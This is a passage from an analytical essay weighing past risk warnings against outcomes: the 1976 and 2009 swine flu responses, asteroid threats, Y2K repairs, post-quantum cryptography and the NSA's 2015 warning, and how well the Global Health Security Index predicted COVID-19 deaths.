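Routine publication of impact risks has since made it harder to accuse astronomers of hiding them, and listing many tiny risks together has made any one of them less newsworthy. Computers at JPL and in Pisa calculate the risks independently and post them online, so anyone could watch the figure for asteroid 2024 YR4 rise and then fall sharply.

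### The swine flu campaign of 1976

Astronomers could withdraw a mistaken warning with almost no consequences, but by the time American health officials stopped their vaccination campaign in 1976, they had already vaccinated more than 40 million people.

The swine flu at Fort Dix, New Jersey, infected more than 200 recruits and killed one. It resembled the virus of 1918, and people under 50 had no antibodies to it. Manufacturers grew flu vaccine in fertilized eggs and were about to slaughter the roosters, so the decision whether to make more vaccine could not wait. On March 13 David Sencer, the director of the Center for Disease Control (CDC), recommended buying enough vaccine for the whole population and starting a campaign to vaccinate everyone. He argued in his memo that the government could tolerate unnecessary spending better than unnecessary deaths. President Ford announced the campaign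 that month beside Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, who had developed the polio vaccines, and Congress provided $135 million.

The manufacturers then refused to release the vaccine unless the government protected them from lawsuits, which Congress agreed to in August. Vaccination began on October 1, and three elderly people soon died after getting their shots at the same clinic in Pittsburgh. Investigators found no sign that the vaccine was responsible, but the deaths dominated the news. By December, swine flu had still not spread beyond the base, and doctors were reporting unusually many cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, among vaccinated people. The government suspended the campaign on December 16 and never resumed it for the general public.

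The 1976 swine flu vaccine seems to have caused about one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome per 100,000 people vaccinated, or roughly 400 in all. Around 20 people died, about one per two million vaccinations. The 1918 flu killed about one American in 150, so almost anyone would have accepted the vaccine's risk in a comparable pandemic. But no pandemic came in 1976, so people took that risk for no benefit.

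Joseph Califano, the new health secretary, dismissed Sencer and asked two Harvard scholars, Neustadt and Fineberg, to find out what had gone wrong. In *The Swine Flu Affair*, they rejected the popular theory that Ford had been looking for votes. They thought flu specialists had been too sure of theories based on very little evidence, mainly the pandemics of 1918, 1957 and 1968. Some health officials had also long wanted a bigger role for preventive medicine, and the campaign offered one.

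Neustadt and Fineberg's most useful criticism is that Sencer presented two decisions as one. The government had to decide quickly whether to make vaccine because of the roosters, but it could have waited to inject it. In their closing chapter, *Reflections*, they suggest that officials could have stored the vaccine and agreed in advance on a trigger for using it, such as a second outbreak of a certain size. One adviser had asked what evidence would make officials change course, but nobody worked out an answer.

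Sencer and the assistant secretary for health were also proud of refusing to put a number on the chance of a pandemic, which they considered unscientific. If they had said in March that the chance was 10 percent, someone could have asked in July whether it was still 10 percent after four months without another outbreak. Ford heard only that a pandemic remained possible, which was as true in July as in March, so he had no reason to reconsider.

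In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, Sencer and Millar (2006) defended the campaign they had run. They argued that the virus might have spread faster than health workers could vaccinate, and that when lives are at stake it is better to overreact. But they accepted that the decision to start vaccinating deserved "serious question and debate".

The risk of waiting depended on how fast the states could vaccinate people. Some skeptical state officials told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have planned and completed the vaccinations within two months of a new outbreak. The real campaign took ten weeks to reach a fifth of the population, and at that rate it would have needed nearly a year to reach everyone. More people would have come to the clinics during a visible epidemic, but perhaps not five times as many a week. Waiting would therefore have been risky too, but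 Sencer never seriously compared that risk with the likelier outcome, in which millions of healthy people took a vaccine they didn't need.

Neustadt and Fineberg worried most about the CDC's reputation. Reporters had trusted it more than almost any other federal agency, and the two men expected its next warning to sound like crying "wolf". They added that nobody had good information about the effect on ordinary Americans, many of whom may simply have heard of flu shots for the first time.

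### The 2009 pandemic and the WHO's advisers

In 2009 a new swine flu spread around the world. The WHO declared a pandemic on June 11, when 74 countries had reported cases. The illness was mild for most people. Later estimates put deaths in the first year at between about 150,000 and 575,000, mostly among people under 65.

Britain had prepared for a "reasonable worst case" of 65,000 deaths, which some journalists reported as a prediction. Fewer than 500 people died in the main waves. The response cost £1.2 billion, according to a London School of Economics blog post.

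Several governments had signed contracts that committed them to buying vaccine once the WHO declared a pandemic, so critics asked who had advised the WHO to declare one. The Independent's *Billions wasted on swine flu pandemic that never came* noted that the profits of the vaccine maker Novartis rose by nearly a third in the first quarter of 2010. In June 2010 the medical journal *BMJ* and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that experts who had helped write the WHO's earlier guidance on flu drugs had taken money from the drugs' manufacturers. The WHO had not published those ties, and it had also kept secret the names of the committee members who advised it during the pandemic, saying this protected them from outside pressure. The Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly criticized the secrecy and the waste of public money.

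The WHO asked Harvey Fineberg, who had coauthored the 1978 report on the swine flu campaign, to lead an official review. In 2011 the reviewers reported finding no evidence of wrongdoing, but they criticized the WHO for keeping the committee members' names secret, having weak rules on conflicts of interest, and lacking a good way to describe a pandemic's severity. The WHO defined a pandemic by how widely a new virus had spread, but many people associated the word with the 1918 flu.

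Laboratories in dozens of countries had found the virus, so the advisers' ties did not make the warning false, but their advice about what to buy deserves more suspicion. Governments had stockpiled the antiviral Tamiflu partly because they hoped it would keep people out of hospital. In 2014, independent reviewers who had finally obtained the full trial reports found that it shortened symptoms by less than a day and found no good evidence that it prevented hospital admissions. Governments may therefore have spent too much on the drug.

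### Weapons scientists and asteroids

After the Cold War, scientists who had designed nuclear weapons and missile defenses needed new work, and some became interested in asteroids. In 1992 Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the first atomic bombs were built, hosted a conference on intercepting asteroids. Critics such as the physicist Robert Park questioned the motives behind this sudden interest. In 1998 a Los Alamos scientist was one of five witnesses at a House hearing on asteroids (Cherry, 1998, *Asteroids*).

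Felicity Mellor, who studies science communication at Imperial College London, developed the criticism in "Colliding Worlds" (2007). Mellor pointed out that a small group of astronomers had repeatedly met with scientists from the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile defense program, although the astronomers were uneasy about weapons in space. Mellor argued that they were drawn along by their own story, which described asteroids as an enemy that technology must defeat and so had to end with a weapon. In Mellor's view, this helped make weapons in space seem legitimate.

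This argument has little bearing on whether asteroids are dangerous. Scientists estimate the impact rate from craters and telescope surveys, which anyone can check without trusting a weapons laboratory. Mellor's criticism of the remedy is stronger, and some astronomers shared the concern. In 1994 Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned that a system able to push asteroids away from the Earth could also push one toward it, and might be the greater danger. In practice, NASA paid for telescopes first and tested deflection with an unarmed spacecraft. The US Air Force also helped fund the search, and in 1999 a program it supported was discovering more near-Earth asteroids than all the others combined.

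Chapman noticed that several astronomers defended Marsden's announcement because the publicity might bring them more funding, though he believed most were sincerely worried about impacts.

### Selling Y2K repairs and quantum security

Y2K consultants earned more when their clients were frightened, but clients could check the basic warning by setting a computer's clock forward. The Social Security Administration, which had nothing to sell, had found the fault on its own. Still, a client without its own programmers couldn't easily tell a failure that would stop the payroll from one that would print the wrong date on a report. Consultants could exaggerate the work needed without inventing the problem, a weaker accusation than the later claim that Y2K was a hoax. Many managers had the opposite interest, because they wanted to put off an expensive job.

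Some companies sell quantum key distribution as an alternative to post-quantum cryptography. It sends a secret key as quantum states, often carried by light through a fiber, and eavesdropping can be detected because it disturbs those states. It can't produce digital signatures, and the two parties still need another method to confirm each other's identity. It also works only over limited distances, so longer networks need relay stations that users must trust. Żarski and colleagues note that several national security agencies consider it suitable only for niche uses and recommend post-quantum cryptography instead.

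Market forecasts also call for caution. The ones Żarski and colleagues collected range from $2.8 billion a year by 2030 to $20.5 billion by 2033, largely because each firm defines the market differently. But Shor's algorithm is published mathematics, and NIST provides its replacement standards for free, so a buyer can accept the threat without buying a vendor's product.

### Why the NSA warned in 2015

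The National Security Agency had damaged its credibility before it told suppliers in 2015 to prepare for quantum computers. Two years earlier, documents leaked by Edward Snowden had indicated that the NSA had put a back door in Dual EC DRBG, a standard method of generating random numbers. Reuters then reported that the agency had secretly paid the company RSA $10 million to make Dual EC DRBG the default in a security product. When the NSA abruptly lost enthusiasm for elliptic curves, many cryptographers looked for a hidden reason.

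*A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2015) reviews the theories. Neal Koblitz was one of the inventors of elliptic-curve cryptography, so he too had a stake in the answer.

Koblitz and Menezes doubted the most obvious theory, that the NSA secretly had a quantum computer or knew that a rival was close to one. Their reason was that the leaked documents showed the agency's quantum work sharing a $79.7 million program with other projects. An agency expecting a breakthrough would probably have spent far more.

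Another theory was that the NSA could break elliptic curves with ordinary computers. The agency had just stopped approving 256-bit curves and now approved only 384-bit ones. The best public attack on a 256-bit curve takes about 2^128 steps, because the number of steps grows with the square root of the number of possible keys. If the NSA had found an attack whose steps grew only with the cube root, breaking a 256-bit curve would take about 2^85 steps, and users would need a 384-bit curve to get back to 2^128. In *A riddle wrapped in a curve*, the cryptographer Matthew Green found this theory the most intriguing.

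Koblitz and Menezes thought it unlikely that the NSA had found a way to break elliptic-curve cryptography, since researchers outside the agency had made no significant progress against well-chosen curves in 30 years. They also argued that the NSA would not knowingly promote mathematically weak cryptography to protect the US government's own secrets, because Russian or Chinese mathematicians might find the same weakness. A back door like the one in Dual EC DRBG is different, because only someone with a secret number can use it. They made much the same argument against the suggestion that the NSA wanted everyone to hurry into post-quantum methods it could already break.

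A stranger theory was that the NSA hoped to trick Russia and China into wasting billions on quantum computers. The NSA's own explanation, given by an official, was that it didn't want government agencies with small budgets to pay for elliptic curves and then have nothing left for the next change. Koblitz and Menezes replied that this made little sense for companies, which would use the NSA's statement as an excuse to delay improvements.

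They also noticed that the NSA had not consulted NIST, and that even its own defensive researchers were surprised. This suggested to them that the motive might have been political. After the scandal, the agency may have wanted to get away from elliptic curves and start again with something new.

Nobody outside the NSA has established why it issued the warning. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed this month make it a little harder to dismiss the idea that the agency knew of an unpublished attack, but outsiders can't yet tell whether there is any connection. For someone deciding whether to replace RSA or elliptic curves, the motive matters less than it seems, because Shor had shown 21 years before the warning that a large enough quantum computer would break both.

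### Proving an attack without publishing it

Cryptographers usually earn trust by publishing everything, but a full account of a better attack also helps attackers. In March 2026, Babbush and colleagues withheld the circuits, or detailed instructions, for their quantum attack on elliptic curves. They were also wary of asking readers to take their word for it, because a cryptocurrency's value depends partly on confidence, and even an unsupported claim that somebody can break it may do damage. One co-author works for the Ethereum Foundation, and Ethereum is a cryptocurrency that would be among the targets.

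Their solution was a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces somebody that a statement is true without revealing why. Suppose a color-blind man has a red ball and a green ball that look identical to him, and a friend wants to prove that they differ. The man holds the balls behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. The friend then says whether he swapped them. A friend who was guessing would get 20 rounds right only about once in a million tries, so the man soon believes that the balls are different, though he never learns which one is red.

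Babbush and colleagues needed to show that they had working circuits as small as they claimed. Their proof uses a program that tests a secret circuit on many inputs, checks the answers and counts the qubits and operations. The program derives the inputs from a digital fingerprint of the circuit, so the researchers couldn't choose easy ones. Another layer of cryptography produces a short certificate that the program ran correctly and the circuit passed. Anyone can check the certificate without seeing the circuit.

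The proof covers two versions of the attack. One needs at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million resource-intensive Toffoli gates, and the other at most 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates. The proof does not cover the better-known figure of half a million physical qubits, which also depends on assumptions about hardware and error correction, and it cannot show when anyone will build the machine.

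Withholding the circuits delayed a comparable public design by only about three months, and the published totals may have shortened that delay by showing other researchers what was possible. In June 2026 an independent group published a construction with similar costs for the main step of the attack, adding two points on an elliptic curve. A public contest then invited people to improve that step. By late July the best entry scored more than 50 percent below the reference circuit on the contest's measure, qubits multiplied by Toffoli gates, though the two used somewhat different counting rules. AI helped with some of the progress.

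## Whether Y2K repair prevented a disaster

Hundreds of computer systems failed around January 1, 2000, but power, banking and telephones kept working almost everywhere. Either years of repair had prevented a disaster, or the threat had been small all along. The best evidence would come from computers that nobody repaired, but the available evidence is incomplete and hard to interpret.

### The case that most of the money was wasted

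In *The Y2K scare*, John Quiggin (2005), an economist at the University of Queensland, argues that organizations should have repaired the few systems that had to run without interruption and fixed the rest only if they broke. This approach, called "fix on failure", is how programmers handle many ordinary bugs. Quiggin's argument isn't just hindsight, because he published a newspaper article headlined "Y2K bug may never bite" in September 1999.

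Quiggin's main evidence is that places that prepared late or very little seem to have suffered no great harm. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999. That November, a British group, Taskforce 2000, advised travelers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around New Year. The Australian Treasury was puzzled that anyone rated Germany and Japan high risks, and thought the greatest immediate threat was a loss of confidence, according to The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*. In the end, neither Italy nor Eastern Europe, where governments had mostly ignored the problem, was seriously disrupted. Schools and small businesses that hadn't prepared reopened in January with few problems.

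Quiggin also thinks people should have changed their minds when so little went wrong in 1999, since programs that work with future dates were already handling dates in 2000. An early draft, *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2004), cites a Gartner forecast that 35 percent of failures would come during 1999, 10 percent on January 1, 2000, and 55 percent later that year. Quiggin knew of no critical system that had failed in 1999, so his best estimate of critical failures in 2000 was also zero.

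The absence of serious failures in 1999 is good evidence that there weren't many to come, but it doesn't rule out a few. Suppose each failure had a 35 percent chance of happening in 1999. The chance of seeing none that year would be about 1 percent if ten were coming, but 27 percent if three were. Gartner also expected failures of chips built into equipment to peak around the date change itself, so a quiet 1999 was weaker evidence about those. Many organizations had also repaired their most important programs by then.

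Quiggin argues that companies spent so much, even if the danger was small, because managers feared blame. Waiting might save some money, but a manager who recommended it would be in trouble if anything broke, perhaps in court. Recommending that everything be repaired carried almost no risk, because an uneventful New Year would look like success. Quiggin thinks the fear of lawsuits helps explain why English-speaking countries did the most repair work.

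In *20 Years Later, the Y2K Bug Seems Like a Joke* (Uenuma, 2019), Koskinen argued that companies don't spend $100 billion on a problem they consider minor, and that the best-informed people spent the most. But if Quiggin is right about blame, high spending mainly shows that managers feared the consequences of a failure, however unlikely it was.

### What the tests had found

Koskinen flew to New York on the last night of 1999 to reassure the public, and said later that he wouldn't have taken the flight if nobody had repaired anything. The evidence that unrepaired systems would have failed comes largely from tests. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) describes many of the faults they exposed. When Chrysler set the clocks forward at a Michigan factory in 1997, the security system wouldn't let anyone in or out. Britain's defense ministry found that its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles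 would not have fired. A Swedish nuclear operator tried the new date on a reactor's computers, which shut the reactor down. BP said one fault on its oil platforms had justified its entire Y2K program.

Some of these stories are better supported than others. Thomas took the Swedish story from a website and heard the BP story from his own consultants, who had found the fault and had an interest in making it seem important.

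The food company Kraft tested 832 of the small computers that control machinery in its factories. About 83 used dates, and roughly three of those would have gone wrong. That is well under 1 percent of the computers tested, but Kraft couldn't know which three without checking, and a faulty one could stop a production line or leave food undercooked.

Forecasters had badly overestimated the danger from chips built into equipment. In late 1998 and early 1999 they expected 2 to 3 percent of these chips to fail, but by the end of 1999 tests pointed to 0.001 percent, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000). A British government report had put the number of devices with such chips at about 7 billion, so lowering the failure rate from 2 percent to 0.001 percent would reduce the expected number of failures from 140 million to 70,000. The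 worst predictions, such as long blackouts, depended heavily on these chips failing.

Payroll, banking and benefits programs were in more danger because they constantly calculate with dates. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which the World Bank funded to coordinate national efforts, concluded that many financial and business systems would have stopped completely without repair. In equipment, by contrast, a "failure" often meant only that a screen or report showed the wrong information. The center was hardly neutral, since it had spent a year promoting repairs, but its distinction between business systems and equipment fits the test results.

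### What failed anyway

The most serious documented harm was to pregnant women in England. The Northern General Hospital in Sheffield used a program called PathLAN to estimate the chance that a woman's baby would have Down's syndrome. The program combined a blood test with the woman's weight, the length of the pregnancy and her age, because the chance rises with age. From January 4, 2000, it calculated the women's ages incorrectly.

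About 150 women at nine hospitals, most of them over 35, were told that they were at low risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome when they were at high risk. Four gave birth to babies with the syndrome, and two others had abortions later than they otherwise would have, according to The Independent's *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening*. An earlier report, The Independent's *Down's test anguish for 154 women after error*, noted that no other British hospital used PathLAN for Down's screening, so the laboratory couldn't count on another hospital to find the fault first.

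The error continued until May 24. Staff had noticed odd results but assumed they were seeing a different mix of women. Thomas says a health visitor uncovered the problem after noticing an unusual number of babies with Down's syndrome, while The Independent credits a routine audit. The audit seems more likely, because the affected women were apparently still 18 to 35 weeks pregnant when the error was found.

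This case shows a weakness of fix on failure. A crashed cash register is obvious, but the laboratory's wrong results looked plausible, and people relied on them for nearly five months.

American intelligence agencies lost data as well. At midnight Greenwich time, a ground system stopped processing information from reconnaissance satellites for two and a half hours. A workaround then provided only a trickle of data from five satellites for several days. Thomas attributes the failure to a mistaken Y2K repair, so it shows a risk of repairing software rather than of leaving it alone. Thomas also describes an Australian utility whose hastily installed replacement system couldn't issue accurate bills. The utility ran out of money, and the state government had to rescue it.

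Thomas and the Senate committee list many smaller failures, including these:

| Place | What failed | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, December 1999 | Card machines that looked four working days ahead | Retailers claimed $5 million in lost sales |
| United States | An electronic transfer of Medicare payments | $50 million arrived a day late |
| United States | Card software that merchants hadn't updated | Some customers paid more than once |
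| Eastern Russia | A boiler pump | 8,900 people lost their heating |
| Ukraine | A system at a nuclear plant | Power output fell by 45 percent |
| France | Finance, personnel and production software | Malfunctions at more than 15 percent of small businesses |

The committee gathered its examples from news reports and other sources, and couldn't confirm that the date change caused them all. Thomas's list also includes 15 nuclear reactor shutdowns in four countries. These are doubtful, because the committee's much longer list mentions faults at several nuclear plants but none of those shutdowns.

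Many more failures probably went unreported. The committee found that 32 countries had reported no incidents to the international center, although reliable news services had reported some in those countries. Its chairman, Senator Bennett, thought many people abroad were simply embarrassed, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*. More than 70 percent of American companies surveyed had experienced Y2K faults even before 2000, and the public had heard about almost none of them.

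Defenders of the repair effort use these hidden failures as evidence that the problem was widespread. But Quiggin points out that if companies could repair the faults before customers noticed, waiting to fix them had worked fairly well.

### What a comparison between countries can show

Italy did more to prepare for Y2K than its reputation suggests. Thomas quotes estimates by the research firm IDC that Italy spent $2.5 billion on Y2K in 1999 and the United States $34 billion. The international center divided such figures by the number of telephone lines, a rough guide to how many digital systems a country had. By that measure, Italy spent $97 per line and the United States $195.

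That makes the gap look smaller than it probably was, because the United States had started years earlier. IDC estimated total American spending at $134 billion, or about $780 per line. If Italy did nearly all its work in 1999, the United States spent about eight times as much per line. Some countries spent far less than Italy. On the center's measure, spending ranged from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria, and the only Bulgarian failure on the Senate committee's list was a problem with internet servers.

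Telephone lines are also a poor measure of how badly a country would suffer if its computers failed. A factory where staff can run the machines by hand can tolerate a fault that would close a more automated one. The committee reported that many late-starting countries switched to manual operation or kept extra staff on duty. Quiggin replies that less advanced countries should have had more trouble because they relied more on old software. Both points can be true, since an office may have old programs and clerks who remember how to work without them.

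A bigger difficulty is that countries benefited from one another's repairs. Suppliers distributed their corrections worldwide, as The Conversation notes, so an Italian company could install a repair that American customers had demanded. Multinational companies fixed their foreign offices and factories. The International Y2K Cooperation Center reported that the cost of repairing a line of code fell from $1 or $2 in 1996 to a few cents as automated tools improved. Teams that started early also learned which kinds of equipment were safe, so others didn't have to retest them.

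An earlier date error shows how preventing a failure can hide the danger. On December 31, 1996, software that mishandled the 366th day of a leap year shut down an aluminum plant and damaged its equipment. A plant in Tasmania used the same software, but its staff heard about the failure in time to override the program. Someone comparing the two plants afterwards might conclude that the Tasmanian plant had never been in danger.

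Italy's experience suggests what one country could save by waiting while others made repairs, but it can't show what would have happened if every country had waited. Similarly, an unvaccinated child may stay healthy because everyone else in town is vaccinated.

Quiggin asks why Australia didn't wait too. It probably could have saved money by waiting, at some risk, but only because larger customers elsewhere were paying for the tools and corrections. He also argues that if every device really needed its own inspection, other countries' work should have been little help. That is a fair criticism of the official advice, which led people to check far too many devices.

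Small businesses are a somewhat better comparison because they were in the same country as large companies that had prepared, and often used the same suppliers. But many ordinary PCs only needed someone to correct the date once after New Year, and the businesses still depended on banks and power companies that had made their repairs. Their experience is good evidence that small shops could wait to make repairs, but little evidence about whether the banks they relied on could have done the same.

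### Was it worth the money?

Nearly everyone agrees that the fault was real, and people disagree less about the repairs than the debate suggests. Quiggin, in *Y2K*, written 25 years after the event, accepts that repairing critical systems was right. He had objected when a government organization on whose board he sat was advised to check even its microwave ovens. His experience is compatible with that of a programmer who replied that tests of laboratory software had found faults that could have affected a company serving millions of patients in Queensland.

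Repairing the main payment and records systems in advance was almost certainly worthwhile. If the owners had all left repairs until their systems failed, they would have been competing for the same programmers while people waited for wages or benefits.

The total amount spent is much harder to defend. The Senate committee called it justified because the evidence in 1998 and early 1999 had made inaction look too dangerous. That is a reasonable way to judge the decision to start, but it doesn't show that each repair was worth its cost. Quiggin found no official comparison of costs and benefits in either the United States or Australia, which spent an estimated 12 billion Australian dollars and then published a 17-page report.

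The best evidence of waste comes from a software manager in the Air Force's Y2K effort, quoted by the National Academies, who thought the service had spent "a lot more than was necessary". Staff had spent months checking more traditional equipment, such as generators and alarms, but repairs or upgrades may have changed only 2 to 5 percent of it, compared with up to half of the service's computer systems and equipment.

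Some of this waste could have been avoided in 1999, but much of the money was already spent. By IDC's figures, only about a quarter of American spending took place that year, and a government that listened to Quiggin in September could have saved only part of that quarter.

Researchers could have measured the benefit more directly by keeping unrepaired copies of a random sample of programs, running them on isolated machines through January 2000, and estimating the cost of each failure. Quiggin found almost no peer-reviewed research on whether the repairs were worth their cost. I think that repair prevented serious trouble with payments and records in the most computerized countries, but that a general collapse was never likely. Nobody can say with much confidence how much less money would have been enough.

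### What the repairs left behind

The repair work had benefits that didn't depend on how dangerous the date error was. The Defense Department didn't know how many critical systems it had until it had to count them for Y2K. Many organizations documented old programs for the first time, and the US Postal Service rebuilt its information systems. Companies learned which suppliers they depended on, and local governments updated their disaster plans. During the date change, emergency managers in all 50 states were for the first time on duty and in direct contact with FEMA at the same time.

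Some repairs only postponed the problem. Instead of storing years as four digits, many programmers kept two digits and had the software read, for example, 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019 and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. This was cheaper, but the program would go wrong in 2020 unless somebody replaced or adjusted it. Other programmers chose later cutoffs, including 2050. Thomas wrote in 2017 that nobody knew how many of these programs were still running.

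The organizations that had managed the work closed quickly. The Senate committee disbanded on February 29, 2000, and the international center planned to close the next day. The National Academies found that the Air Force made "little formal effort" to apply what it had learned from Y2K to improving computer security. Y2K had shown that commanders needed to be involved, because computer failures could disrupt whole missions. Yet the Air Force returned responsibility for protecting critical infrastructure to its communications and computer staff, who had to win the commanders' attention again.

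Even the new inventory of systems would soon be out of date without money to maintain it. It also gave an enemy a list of targets, so security staff saw a case for classifying it, which would have made it harder for the people who looked after the systems to use.

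## COVID-19 as a test of pandemic preparedness

Pandemic preparedness is the only one of the four fields whose threat has occurred at full scale. COVID-19 broke out in Wuhan, China, in December 2019, and by the end of 2023 countries had reported nearly seven million deaths from it. The true number is probably several times higher. Earlier research helped scientists develop vaccines in less than a year. Until vaccines were available, countries relied on tests, masks and emergency plans, which failed badly in some of the places experts had rated best prepared.

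### The countries at the top of the ranking

In October 2019, two months before the outbreak, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the first Global Health Security Index. NTI works to prevent attacks with weapons of mass destruction. Researchers at the Economist Intelligence Unit answered 140 questions about each of 195 countries, using only public information. The questions covered six categories: preventing outbreaks, detecting them, responding quickly, treating the sick, following international norms, and the "risk environment", which includes political stability and public confidence in the government.

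NTI's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index Finds No Country Is Prepared for Epidemics* (2019) reported an average score of 40.2 out of 100. Fewer than 5 percent of countries required a yearly test of their emergency operations centers. The United States ranked first with 83.5, followed by the United Kingdom.

President Trump cited the ranking on February 26, 2020, to reassure Americans about the new virus. Cameron and Jennifer Nuzzo replied in *The United States Must Lead in the Fight Against Coronavirus* that the U.S. score of 83.5 was only a "flat 'B'". Cameron had run the White House directorate for epidemics, and Nuzzo, an epidemiologist, had helped create the Index. Despite its overall score, the country ranked 175th for access to healthcare and got zero for public confidence in the government, according to NTI's *The U.S. and COVID-19*.

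Patel and Sridhar (2021), in *Toward better pandemic preparedness*, compared the ranking with how countries fared in the pandemic. Within two years the United States had more than 700,000 deaths, the highest total in the world. The United Kingdom's chief scientific adviser had said in March 2020 that 20,000 deaths would be a "good outcome", and the country had seven times that number.

### Why the first comparisons were misleading

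*The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020) found that countries with high scores on the Index neither detected the virus sooner nor lost fewer people. They should have done both if the Index measured readiness. Air traffic from China predicted how soon a country detected its first case much better than its score did. Countries with higher scores had somewhat more deaths per million people, and scores from the WHO's expert evaluations showed the same pattern. *Explaining covid-19 performance* (Baum, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) reported that the pattern still held in October 2020.

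Preparedness probably did not cause more deaths in countries that scored higher on the Index. Countries with good health services record deaths more completely. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* estimates that each additional five points on the Index was associated with a rise of about 11 percent in the share of COVID-19 deaths a country recorded. High-scoring countries also tend to be rich, so they have more old people, who were much more likely to die of COVID-19. They also have busier airports, and many had their first wave early. In the larger European Union countries and the United Kingdom, higher scores were associated with more deaths at first, but Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that this association had reversed by July 2021.

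Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, tried to correct for age and missing records in 183 countries. They used excess deaths, meaning all deaths above the number expected in normal times, which include COVID-19 deaths that no doctor diagnosed. They then divided each country's excess deaths by the number it would have had if people of each age had died at the American rate:

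Mortality ratio = excess deaths / sum over all ages of (US COVID-19 death rate at that age × people of that age)

Suppose the American rate was 1 death per 1,000 people under 65 and 14 per 1,000 people over 65. At those rates, a young country with 9.5 million people under 65 and 0.5 million over would have 9,500 + 7,000 = 16,500 deaths. An older country with 8 million under 65 and 2 million over would have 8,000 + 28,000 = 36,000. If each country actually had 33,000 excess deaths, their crude excess death rates would be identical, but the ratio of excess deaths to expected deaths would be 2.0 in the young country and 0.9 in the older one.

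Before this adjustment, the correlation between Index scores and excess deaths was +0.11, too weak to distinguish from zero. (A correlation of +1 would mean that deaths rose exactly in line with scores, and −1 that they fell exactly in line.) After it, the correlation was −0.39, so better-prepared countries tended to have fewer excess deaths for the age of their populations. Squaring −0.39 gives about 0.15, so scores accounted for roughly 15 percent of the variation in age-adjusted excess deaths between countries.

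The result depends on who estimated the deaths. Ledesma and colleagues used figures from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation in Seattle. When they switched to estimates by the WHO or *The Economist*, the relationship disappeared. In countries scoring below 40, the Seattle estimates are generally two to three times the WHO's. Many of those countries lack reliable death records, so all three groups fill the gaps with statistical models. Ledesma and colleagues suspect that the WHO and *The Economist* rely too heavily on official COVID-19 counts. They may be right, since a study of bodies in Zambia found ten times as many COVID-19 deaths as the government had reported. Settling the question would require better death records.

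Three of the paper's eight authors worked for NTI and a fourth, Nuzzo, also had a stake in the Index, though the paper declares no competing interests. It says the analysis "confirms" the value of preparedness, which is too strong for a result that appears in one of three sets of estimates. Only the risk environment category was associated with fewer deaths in all three. That category mostly measures how well a country is governed, which a health ministry can't do much about.

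### Islands, trust and wealth

Including islands makes the Index look like a worse predictor of pandemic deaths than it is. The 49 islands had lower scores on average than the 145 other jurisdictions, but only about 59 excess deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 155 elsewhere. Many closed their borders early and kept the virus out. *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes* found that islands with longer periods of strict border closure had lower excess mortality. The Index, however, gave countries higher scores if they had avoided travel restrictions in earlier outbreaks.

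| Comparison | Deaths counted | Correlation with Index score |
|---|---|---|
| Haider and colleagues | Reported, first half of 2020 | +0.31 |
| Baum and colleagues | Reported, to October 19, 2020 | +0.35 |
| Ledesma and colleagues | Excess, 2020–2021 | +0.11 |
| Ledesma and colleagues | Excess, adjusted for age | −0.39 |
| Non-islands only | Excess, adjusted for age | −0.53 |
| Islands only | Excess, adjusted for age | −0.17, too weak to distinguish from zero |

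The strong result for non-islands also relies on estimates from the Seattle institute, so it may not hold with other data.

Several researchers looked for what the Index had missed. In December 2021, Rose, Paterra and other members of the Index's own team reported in *Analysing COVID-19 outcomes in the context of the 2019 Global Health Security* that countries with more social cohesion, less corruption and less political polarization had fewer excess deaths. They chose the Index measures in their model by dropping the weakest until about two-thirds of the rest were statistically significant, which makes findings look firmer than they are. Oddly, countries that practiced their response plans had slightly more deaths, but it would be unwise to conclude that exercises do harm.

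Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, compared 177 countries and found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and either infections or the share of infected people who died. Infections were lower where people trusted the government and, especially, one another. If trust was the cause, raising every country to at least Denmark's level of trust between people might have prevented 40 percent of infections. That assumption is far from certain, because Denmark also has a rich, competent government and low inequality, and a comparison of countries can't easily separate their effects from those of trust.

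Wealth may explain much of what the Index seemed to predict. In *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied 59 countries with complete monthly death records. Across all 59, higher scores were associated with lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. When they analyzed advanced and emerging economies separately, the association weakened and in most years was no longer statistically significant. Advanced economies had higher average scores than emerging ones (about 58 versus 47) and fewer excess deaths. Those differences could produce the overall association even if scores made no difference within either group.

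This doesn't prove that preparedness was useless, because each group has fewer countries and a narrower range of scores, which makes a real effect harder to detect. The sample also contains few poor countries. Higher Index scores for early detection and for risk environment were each associated with lower mortality in 2021.

### What a readiness score is for

*Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?* (Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer, 2023) argues that critics were wrong to judge the scores by whether they predicted outcomes. Governments and donors use the scores to find gaps, such as the lack of a working laboratory. Filling these gaps is necessary for a good response but doesn't guarantee one. Good leadership and public trust matter too, but countries can't hold one another accountable for those, whereas they can agree that every country should have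 a laboratory. Rose and colleagues compare the scores to a fire inspection, where the inspector can check the alarms but can't tell whether people will leave when they ring.

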